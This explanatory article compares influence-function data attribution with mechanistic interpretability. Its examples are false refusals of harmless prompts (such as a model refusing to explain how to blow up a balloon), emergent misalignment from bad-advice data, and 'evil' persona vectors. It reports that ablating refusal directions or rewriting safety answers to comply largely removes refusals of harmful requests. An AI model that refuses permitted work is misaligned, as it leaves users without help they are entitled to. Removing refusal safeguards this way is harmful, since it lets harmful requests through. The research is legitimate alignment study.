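# When training-data attribution and mechanistic interpretability disagree about a model's behavior

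## What each method measures, and when two explanations conflict

Training-data attribution and mechanistic interpretability are two ways of explaining why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, text is repeatedly run through the network and the parameters are adjusted until the network predicts the text well. Nobody specifies the resulting behavior line by line, so when a model does something odd, there is no line of code that explains it. Researchers use data attribution to estimate how much each training example contributed to the behavior, and mechanistic interpretability to look for the parts of the trained network that produce it.

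Data attribution identifies training examples that helped produce what a model wrote. Citing sources is also called "attribution", but it is a separate task, because a citation has to support what the model wrote. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction.

The two fields developed separately. In *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which announced influence estimates for models of up to 52 billion parameters, Anthropic described interpretability as working upward from small units and data attribution as working downward from observable behavior, and expected the two to eventually "meet in the middle". Few studies have applied both to a single behavior, so comparing them usually means relying on papers that used different models and prompts.

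A chat model's refusal of a harmless request is a convenient example because researchers have studied this behavior through both the training data and the model's internals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a common type of safety data and asked it how to blow up a balloon. The model apologized, declined to explain anything that might cause harm, and added a reminder to handle balloons carefully. Such answers, called false refusals or over-refusals, are a side effect of safety fine-tuning, a later, shorter round of training on dangerous requests paired with refusals.

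To compare explanations, we need a number for them to explain. Here it is the behavior measure $B$, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model fails to answer. Let $D$ be the training data, which in Kim and Kim's case is 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers plus 256 safety examples. Let $A$ be the training procedure, meaning everything else that goes into making the model, such as the architecture, starting parameters, optimization algorithm and random seed. Training on $D$ yields parameters $\theta = A(D)$, and $B(\theta)$ is the refusal rate of the resulting model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, warn that the architecture, the algorithm, the rest of the dataset and even the seed can change how much one example matters. An example's influence is therefore defined only for a particular $A$ and $D$.

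### Removing data and training again

The most direct way to find out what a set of examples $S$ did is to train the model again without it. The removal effect is the difference this makes:

$$R(S) = B(A(D)) - B(A(D \setminus S))$$

Here $D \setminus S$ is the training data without $S$. A positive value means $S$ raised the refusal rate. Testing each set requires a full training run, so the examples of a large dataset can't be tested one by one.

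Kim and Kim used a similar test, in which they kept all 256 safety examples but edited the answers. A typical safety answer opens with a boilerplate refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), then gives a rationale explaining what is illegal or dangerous about the request. Kim and Kim trained one copy of the model on complete answers and another on the rationales alone. On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the first copy failed to answer 61 percent and the second failed to answer 29 percent. (A second language model judged the responses and counted half-hearted answers as failures.) Training on rationales alone made the model only slightly less safe. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one benchmark and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. This is a clean example of counterfactual retraining, which means retraining a model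 with chosen data removed, repeated or changed.

It also shows that such a result can be interpreted in more than one way. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal in front of every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", the model still failed on 56 percent of the harmless prompts. The apology itself may matter less than the use of the same opening in every safety answer. In another experiment, they added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance on harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 88 to 72 percent, while compliance on "drug" prompts stayed at 80 percent, which looks like a learned link between a word and a refusal. The largest drop came with "money", from 60 to 36 percent. But compliance on "money" prompts also fell to 42 percent in each of the four versions that attached the refusal to a different word,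 so most of the drop did not depend on attaching the refusal to "money".

An influence function is a formula that estimates the effect of a single example without retraining. It starts from a smaller change than removal: suppose one example $z$ counted slightly more than the others. Training would then look for the parameters

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

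where $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell(z_i, \theta)$ is the loss (how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts example $z_i$), and $\varepsilon$ is the small extra weight. At the minimum the slope of this whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows how the minimum moves: by $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$ per unit of extra weight. Multiplying by the slope of $B$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in behavior, and the result is the influence function:

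$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta B(\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)$ gives how the loss on $z$ would change if each parameter rose slightly, and the minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter change large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient $\nabla_\theta B(\hat\theta)$ gives how the behavior measure responds to each parameter. Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so $I(z)/n$ estimates the removal effect of $z$.

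For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts a single number, the loss is half the squared error, and the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training sets the prediction to the mean, 4. Let $B$ be the prediction. For the example 10, the gradient of the loss is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the influence is 6 and the estimated removal effect is $6/4 = 1.5$. Retraining without the 10 gives a mean of 2, so the true removal effect is 2. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because it assumes a small change to the data and removing the 10 drops a quarter of them. Large networks have other sources of error too, partly because their training seldom ends at a true minimum.

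This formula can't be applied directly to a refusal rate, because a count of refusals has no gradient. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, worked around the same problem for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad advice starts giving harmful answers in general. They drew ten answers to each test question, had a judge model score them, and weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its score lay from the average for that question. The weighted gradient contrasts worse answers with better ones to the same question, so it does not just pick up what all the answers share, such as being in English. They then checked the resulting ranking of training examples by retraining, with twelve runs for each condition. Removing the highest-ranked 20 percent of training examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45 to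 40 percent, while removing the lowest-ranked 20 percent raised it to almost 55. Removing a random 20 percent, as a matched control, barely changed the rate. Without that control, the 5-point drop would be very weak evidence that the ranking had found the examples responsible.

### Switching parts off in a finished model

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model after training, when its parameters are fixed. A prompt passes through the network layer by layer, and at each layer every word or word fragment has a long list of numbers called its activations. In a transformer, the design nearly all language models share, the layers read from and add to a running list called the residual stream. A component is any part of the model that researchers can study on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head (which moves information from one word to another), or a learned feature. A circuit is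 a set of connected components said to carry out a behavior. A circuit for false refusals might consist of components that react to "blow up" and later ones that start an apology.

Ablation tests such a claim. Researchers switch a component $C$ off, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare:

$$E(C) = B(\theta) - B(\theta_{C\ \mathrm{off}})$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe turning $C$ off as replacing its activations with reference values, which can be zeros, averages, or the activations from another prompt. The effect can depend on which the researcher picks. They also separate necessity (how much of the behavior disappears when $C$ is off) from sufficiency (how much remains when everything except $C$ is off), and they recommend comparing both against random sets of components of the same size.

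For refusal, the component that researchers have studied most is a direction in activation space. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found such directions by subtraction: they averaged the activations over 32 prompts that the model should refuse, averaged them again over 32 harmless prompts, and took the difference. With that difference scaled to length one and written $r$, ablation removes whatever part of an activation $x$ lies along it:

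$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\, r$$

Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha r$, to strengthen the behavior, or subtracts it to weaken the behavior. Researchers have to choose the strength $\alpha$. Joad and colleagues took the smallest value that made the model refuse at least 90 percent of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones under a threshold. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes choosing the value that gives the most misaligned answers while keeping at most 10 percent of the output incoherent.

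In three open chat models, ablating the refusal direction computed from safety prompts pushed false refusals toward zero, but it also removed most refusals of harmful requests of the same type. The direction that researchers find depends a good deal on the prompts they use. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer, and many of the eleven pointed in quite different directions. When they pooled harmful prompts from all the categories, ablating the safety direction turned only 2 to 14 percent of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 70 to 87 percent into answers. Joad and colleagues treat these interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it mediates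 refusal.

Sparse autoencoders give a finer-grained view of a model's activations. They are small auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a sparse autoencoder feature, is a direction in the model's activations that often matches a recognizable concept. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found features that causally affect refusal in two open chat models. Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they fire on harmful prompts that the model refuses than on harmless prompts that it answers. They found a small core of features that recurs across categories of refusal and a long tail associated with particular styles, such as legal disclaimers. Steering along the average of the top ten features reproduced the general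 rise in refusals, while using ten random features had a much weaker effect.

### Why neither number gives the other

The removal effect compares two models with different training histories, while the ablation effect compares one model with a copy in which $C$ has been ablated. Retraining without the examples in $S$ may build $C$ more weakly, in another place, or exactly as before, and the formula for $E(C)$ doesn't account for these possibilities.

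The effect of removing training examples can differ greatly from the effect of ablating a component. If a model learns to refuse from a thousand near-identical examples, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but ablating the direction they jointly produced may eliminate refusal. Conversely, removing a set of examples may have a large effect while ablating any single component has little, because other components can compensate. The examples that strengthened a component may also not be the ones that created it. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that models refuse a fair amount even before fine-tuning, which suggests that safety data strengthen a mechanism that had already formed during pretraining.

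One of Kim and Kim's side experiments comes close to measuring both kinds of change on the same behavior in the same model. They applied SCANS, a published steering method for reducing false refusals, to each of the two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on complete refusals and the other on rationales alone. The shares of XSTest-Safe prompts that went unanswered, converted from the compliance rates they report, were as follows.

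| Training data | No steering | Steering with SCANS |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and rationale | 61% | 48% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 26% |

Changing the data lowered the rate by 32 points, and steering lowered it by 13. If the two effects added up, doing both would leave 16 percent of the prompts unanswered, but it left 26 percent. On OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts, the same sum predicts 26 percent, and the result was 32 percent. Knowing both separate effects was therefore not enough to predict the combined result. Interaction indices measure this shortfall, which would make sense if steering mostly corrects a problem that the edited data had already removed. However, these results come from one model, the percentages have no error bars, and SCANS is a different intervention from an ablation.

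Intervening on the same component can have different effects during and after training. Paulo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that intervening on "evil persona" features in a finished model can raise or lower misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another group's finding that steering away from the persona direction throughout a full fine-tuning run raised broad misalignment from about 24 to about 51 percent, while steering by the same amount along a random direction lowered it. Plausibly, the optimizer compensates. If steering keeps pulling the activations away from a direction that would reduce the loss, training can teach the network to push harder toward that direction.

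### Three kinds of disagreement

When a data account and a component account of a behavior look incompatible, they often answer different questions. "The model refuses to discuss balloons because its safety data open with boilerplate refusals" and "the model refuses because its activations move along a refusal direction" can both be true, just as a house can burn down both because its wiring was faulty and because wood is flammable. The refusal work fits this description. Joad and colleagues cite Kim and Kim's result as consistent with their own picture of a shared core of refusal features plus a layer of style. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different versions of Llama and it is not obvious that the core-and-style picture predicts that "Thank you for asking!" would bring false refusals back.

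In other cases, one of the two numbers is a bad estimate of what it is meant to measure. Influence functions take a lot of compute, so Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested whether they could be approximated using only some of a model's layers. In almost all the settings they tried, the approximation's correlation with the full calculation was above 0.9. The exceptions were bad medical advice and wrong answers to math problems, where the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when they used only every fifth or sixth layer. Comparing such an approximate ranking with a component account could produce a conflict that disappears once the skipped layers are restored. This conflict is hypothetical, since Kowal and colleagues used the full set of attention layers for most of their results. The general remedy is to measure the quantity directly, by retraining or by a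 real ablation, before interpreting the disagreement.

The two accounts contradict each other only if they predict different results for the same intervention. The component account identifies which direction carries a behavior, but that alone does not imply which training examples to delete. To make that prediction, we must also assume that the examples whose activations lie furthest along the direction are the ones that teach the behavior. We can then use the direction to rank the training data, and this ranking can conflict with the one given by influence scores.

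Kowal and colleagues ran this comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained one kind of bad example (extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or faulty math). They then scored every training example in four ways to explain the resulting "evil" answers. The first was the ordinary influence function. The second and third were quick scores that use a persona vector $v$, a direction in the activations that corresponds to evil behavior. One of these, the vector filter, is the product $v \cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation on the training example. The other, projection difference, first subtracts from $a$ the activation on the answer that the model would have given anyway. The fourth method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but sets $B$ equal to the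 activation along $v$.

The scores that used the vector mostly agreed with each other more than the quick vector scores agreed with ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure "fundamentally different notions of influence". Measuring different things is not in itself a conflict, but each ranking also implies a testable prediction that deleting its top examples and retraining will make the model less evil. On Qwen, the hybrid did best on all four datasets. The quick vector scores beat ordinary influence functions where the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They did worse than influence functions on faulty math, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the methods that used the vector beat ordinary influence functions.

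The same held outside these artificial datasets. On OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations with a small share of toxic ones, the vector filter gave the best results. A model trained on only the 5 percent of conversations that the filter ranked safest did as well on a test of instruction-following as a model trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the full-dataset model. So the contradiction is well documented. Which explanation of a behavior does better depends on the model and the data, and can differ between medical advice and arithmetic.

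These experiments compare two ways of ranking data, one of which uses a direction from interpretability. They don't show whether that direction is the part of the network that produces the evil answers. For refusal, Joad and colleagues did not use their directions to rank training examples, and Kim and Kim changed all the safety answers together, so we don't yet have competing predictions from the two accounts. Getting and testing them would not be hard. Researchers could rank the 256 safety examples once by how far their activations lie along the refusal direction and once by their influence on the false-refusal rate. They could then retrain the model without the top fifth of each list in turn, and check whether each retrained model still refuses harmless questions about balloons.

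### Shared techniques and what they leave open

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that data attribution, component attribution and feature attribution differ far more in perspective than in technique. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as words or pixels. All three methods assign scores for a model's output on a test input, using one of three techniques: changing something and observing the output, taking gradients, or fitting a simple linear model. The table gives one example of each.

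| Technique | Parts of the input | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image | Leave one example out and retrain | Replace a component's activations |
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Influence functions | Attribution patching: slope times the change in activation |
| Linear approximation | LIME: fit a linear model around one input | Datamodels: predict the output from which examples were in the training set | COAR: predict the effect of ablating a set by adding up scores |

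The parallels have practical uses. Zhang and colleagues point to the empty cells in their own, longer table. For example, second-order gradient methods are standard for data attribution but almost absent from component attribution. The parallels also explain why both fields share certain weaknesses. A method that perturbs one training example or attention head at a time misses the effects of combinations.

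Two scores can come from the same technique and still not be comparable, though. Leaving an example out and switching a head off are both perturbations, but only the first requires retraining the model, and their common form gives no way to convert one score into the other. Zhang and colleagues describe how eight popular feature-attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network's behavior near a given input. These methods can still give conflicting explanations of one prediction, because they differ in what they count as "near" and in how they measure the fit. If methods that perturb the same thing can disagree within one framework, the framework gives little reason to expect agreement between methods that perturb different things. The paper only hypothesizes that data and component attribution fit the same scheme, and it leaves the settings in which different types of attribution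 "may support or contradict one another" to future research.

Since then, several groups have tried to build the missing connection by changing the target of the influence formula. Instead of a refusal rate, $B$ can be any differentiable quantity, including the activity of a component. Concept Influence does this with a direction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which calls the influence of data on such internal parts "largely unexplored", traces the training origins of neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, and tests the results by intervening on the data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) targets a learned set of rules over sparse autoencoder features, for cases in which nobody knows the circuit beforehand. Researchers can use such methods to investigate whether the boilerplate refusals produced the refusal direction, which neither the removal effect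 nor the ablation effect can settle alone. The result is still an influence score, and how far such scores can be trusted depends on how well they predict the effects of retraining.

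## Why influence scores can mispredict what retraining does

Influence scores usually predict the effect of retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression, but they often fail for neural networks. These errors can be mistaken for a disagreement between training-data attribution and mechanistic interpretability.

### From a deleted example to a computed score

The formula estimates the effect of removing an example by linearly scaling up the effect of a tiny change in its weight, which is why its estimate for the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 was too small. The error should be negligible when one example in a million is removed, but practical tests usually remove hundreds or thousands at once. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that, on a small image classifier, this error grew sharply with the share of data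 removed.

The derivation also assumes that training ended at the one set of parameters with the lowest loss. In practice, developers often stop earlier, and a large network can fit its data equally well in many ways. Suppose the model of the four numbers has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $a + b$. Every pair that adds up to 4 is equally good, so the loss is flat in one direction and the Hessian has no inverse. The standard fix is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. In the earlier one-parameter model, damping changes the influence of the 10 from 6 to $12/(2+\lambda)$, which is close to 6 if $\lambda$ is tiny but only 3 if $\lambda$ is 2. Damping acts like a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, so a damped score describes a model that has to stay near them.

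Then there is the size of the Hessian. For a model with 8 billion parameters it has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The usual approximation is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied to large language models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out its steps. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores how a change in one layer alters the curvature in another. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations $a$ that enter the layer, and the slopes $\delta$ of the loss with respect to what leaves it. If the two lists vary independently, two small tables are enough to reconstruct the layer's curvature:

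$$H_W \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block of curvature has about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have about 17 million each, and inverting those two is enough to invert the full block. The independence assumption makes the amounts of curvature wrong, so the final step keeps the directions given by $A$ and $S$ but remeasures the curvature along each as the average squared gradient in that direction.

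TracIn and TRAK avoid the full Hessian in other ways. TracIn measures how closely a training example's gradient lines up with the test example's gradient at each saved training checkpoint, then adds up the results. TRAK randomly projects the gradients onto far fewer dimensions and corrects for curvature there, using a matrix small enough to invert.

Using a smooth proxy, such as the probability of some chosen text, in place of a measure like refusal rate also introduces error. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) looked for training examples that made a model's answers right or wrong, but computed influence on the loss of the completions instead of on correctness. The proxy can change without the behavior changing, as when a model becomes slightly less likely to write a wrong solution but still writes it.

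The choice of loss can change how training documents rank by influence. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct next word or word fragment. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. The two gradients point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient is smaller by a factor of $1-p$. A word that the model predicts with 99 percent confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much under cross-entropy, even if it is the word that states the fact. In one case, with the same model and data, switching the loss moved a document that had taught the model a fact from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first.

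### What influence functions estimate instead

Researchers first attributed these errors to influence functions themselves. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) showed that influence estimates can be poor even when the Hessian is computed exactly. It compared the influence ranking with the results of retraining for a network small enough to allow this computation, trained to classify iris flowers. The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but only 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

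Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. The first is that retraining starts from the initial parameters, while an influence function starts from the finished model. The second is damping, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The third is that training stops early, so further training would change the model even if no data were removed. The fourth is the error from the linear approximation, and the fifth is the numerical error from inverting the Hessian. The first three accounted for most of the gap on every task, including language modeling with a two-layer model.

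These three parts are differences in the question being answered, so Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that fits. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished parameters $\theta^s$ and looks for

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

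Here $D_i$ measures how far the new model's output on training example $i$ is from the finished model's. The minus sign in front of $\ell(z,\theta)$ rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to those of the finished model. Minimizing this objective shows how the model would change if it had to get worse at one example while predicting everything else much as before.

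For five image networks, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. The predictions' correlation with the results of retraining from the original initial weights ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the proximal response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Rank correlations, which matter more when choosing examples from a list, varied more, dropping to 0.52 for one network.

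Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. It is a weaker guide to where a behavior came from, because it describes a small edit to one finished model, which makes it closer to an ablation than to a removal effect. An example that mattered mostly by changing the course of early training could have a large removal effect and a small influence score. This last point is inferred from the definitions, and these experiments did not test it.

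### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the answer is mostly no. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 250 examples, 20 of them harmful, and tested whether influence scores could identify the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. On Llama2, the top-ranked example was harmful at most 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a random pick. On Mistral, the best figure was 21 percent. Simply comparing the model's activations on the answer and on each training example ranked a harmful example first at least 96 percent of the time, but it placed only 51 and 16 percent of the harmful examples near the top.

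Li and colleagues give three explanations. First, damping can be so large relative to the curvature that $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is almost the same as dividing by $\lambda$, and the Hessian has little effect. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian did about equally well. Second, they observed that the scores were unstable as fine-tuning went on. Third, changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters equally far, yet only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. This third argument is weaker, because an influence function also multiplies the movement by the gradient of the behavior measure, which accounts for the movement's direction as well as its length.

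The study did not test EK-FAC, and in most of its tests it assumed that the influential examples were those in the matching category. Its one retraining check used three datasets. On two of them, models trained on examples chosen by influence did worse than models trained on examples chosen by activation similarity, and on the third all methods did about equally well.

Yu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents could have taught it each fact. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time and EK-FAC 70 percent. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK recovered fewer than a tenth of them and EK-FAC 45 percent. A low score for one of fifty interchangeable documents may still be a fair estimate of the effect of removing it. Activation similarity did poorly throughout, although it had done well in tests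 by Li and colleagues. A plausible reason is that harmful requests produce similar activations, whereas finding one invented fact among many of the same form requires something more specific.

Yu and colleagues partly fixed these failures by combining the log-odds loss with a rule that counts only the highest-scoring words in each document. With both changes, one simple gradient method found all of the right documents, up from 1 percent, on a dataset with 50 documents per fact and misleading lookalikes. On a separate benchmark, the log-odds loss improved predictions of what retraining would do by up to 4.9 times. Some of the earlier bad results may therefore have come more from how researchers computed influence than from a lack of signal in the gradients.

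In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores in pretraining, using GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on a corpus without that pattern, which confirmed that the models had learned most of the patterns from the removed sentences. They then checked the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each test sentence. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of those sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30 percent, while a keyword search found the sentences with reflexives perfectly.

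Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with "his". Sindlinger and colleagues cite parallel work by Dai and colleagues, who removed the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern and found that accuracy fell more than after removing random ones. Because an example can contribute even if it seems irrelevant, when influence scores and an internal feature pick out different training examples, people cannot settle which is right by judging which examples look relevant.

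Facts were harder to trace to particular sentences. Filtering out the sentences that support the tested facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned just one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

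### Changing the weight of an example, or changing its content

Removing the training examples with high influence scores often has no more effect than removing random ones, though it should have more if the scores identify examples that matter. In July 2026, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee) reported that targeted filtering had little effect on most of the broad habits it studied in an OLMo model, such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Luo and colleagues asked whether the problem lies in which examples are chosen or in using deletion to act on them.

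The experiment tested abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and a fine-tuning set of 64,000 examples. The proxy for abstention was the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 separate questions, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. EK-FAC then ranked the training examples by their influence on this proxy. A request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer that declined, ranked near the top, while a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with a confident answer, ranked near the bottom.

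Luo and colleagues took 1,600 examples, or 2.5 percent of the data, from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers with refusals ("aligned" rewriting) or agreements to comply ("opposed" rewriting). They did the same to random sets of equal size. Every run started from the same base model and used the same order of training data, so reshuffling could not explain the differences.

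Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than those of the random sets and were sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights or selecting 1.25 or 5 percent of the data did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting could raise or lower abstention, and larger sets generally changed it more. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after aligned rewriting.

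| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered, but the effect was concentrated in the kinds of questions Luo and colleagues had targeted. There was no consistent advantage over random rewriting on questions that merely lacked context.

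The influence formula itself suggests why the two kinds of intervention differ. Deleting an example $z$ should change the behavior by about $-I(z)/n$, and doubling its weight by $+I(z)/n$. Replacing it with a rewritten example $z'$ should change the behavior by about

$$\frac{I(z') - I(z)}{n}$$

The effect of replacing an answer can be large even if $I(z)$ is zero, because the new answer has its own influence. This would also explain why the bottom-ranked examples were the better targets in three of the four models: their original answers worked against abstention, so replacing them removes that influence and adds influence toward abstention. Luo and colleagues found that the new answers changed these examples' scores from negative to positive. However, the formula holds only for small changes, and they warn against treating a rewrite as a test of the original score.

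If deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining produces no visible change in a behavior, that is evidence that those examples were not necessary for the behavior under that training procedure. The ranking may still have found the questions where a different answer would change the behavior. The remaining data may have been enough to produce the behavior without them, or the effect of deletion may have been too small to see. Deletion can also change the behavior, as it did when Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a narrow dataset of bad advice.

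A successful rewrite also doesn't show that the original example caused the behavior. If someone replaced 1,600 recipes with refusals and the model began to refuse more, the recipes would not be the reason it had refused before. The random controls add evidence that some questions are better than others for teaching abstention. That is useful for changing a model, but it doesn't show where the model's present behavior came from.

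Luo and colleagues also compared influence with a component-based ranking. They trained a probe to find the direction in the activations that separates unanswerable from answerable questions, then rewrote the training examples furthest along it. Under opposed rewriting, this selection did about as well as influence. Under aligned rewriting it added little, probably because many of those examples already declined to answer, so training on $z'$ had much the same effect as training on $z$. The data-based and component-based rankings disagreed, and the outcome depended on how the researchers rewrote the examples. The experiment doesn't show whether the examples furthest along the direction had created it.

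Luo and colleagues found the same contrast between reweighting and rewriting when they tested refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B, but choosing examples by influence did not always have more effect than choosing them at random. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 0.84 with unchanged data, 0.42 after opposed rewriting of the top-ranked examples, and 0.63 after the same rewriting of random ones. On a set of adversarial requests, both selections lowered the score from 0.79 to about 0.34, so almost any 1,600 compliant answers would apparently have had the same effect. Aligned rewriting of the top-ranked examples halved the score on XSTest, which Luo and colleagues interpret as more refusals of harmless prompts.

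### One trained model or the training procedure

Because the random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, two runs on the same data can produce different models. If $s$ is the seed, the removal effect for one run is

$$R_s(S) = B(A(D, s)) - B(A(D \setminus S, s))$$

and the average of $R_s(S)$ over many seeds describes the training procedure. The two can come apart. Imagine a procedure that always yields a model refusing 30 percent of harmless prompts. Without the examples in $S$, half the runs refuse 10 percent and the other half 50 percent. The average removal effect is zero, yet in every single run the examples made a difference of 20 points.

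*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. A training example's influence is then the change it makes to that distribution, which may be to its average, spread or whole shape. In a small regression problem, the training point with the largest effect on the average prediction was not the one with the largest effect on the distribution. Removing a neighboring point moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more. A method that ranks examples by average effect can miss such a point.

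Influence functions also have a better justification than the original one, and it does not require the loss to have a single minimum. Under certain assumptions, as training gets longer, they approximate the result of tracing a small change in an example's weight through every training step. This suggests that influence scores can be informative about the distribution of retrained models even when they predict any particular retrained model badly.

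It is less clear how much the seed matters in practice. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a large image collection, even retraining without one example gave noisy results. *f-INE* accounts for this noise by treating influence estimation as a hypothesis test under training randomness. However, *dattri* (2024) reports that the benchmark scores of attribution methods varied little over five seeds in two small image models, except for methods that did very poorly. But a method's average score can be stable even when its scores for individual examples vary, and explaining one behavior requires the individual scores.

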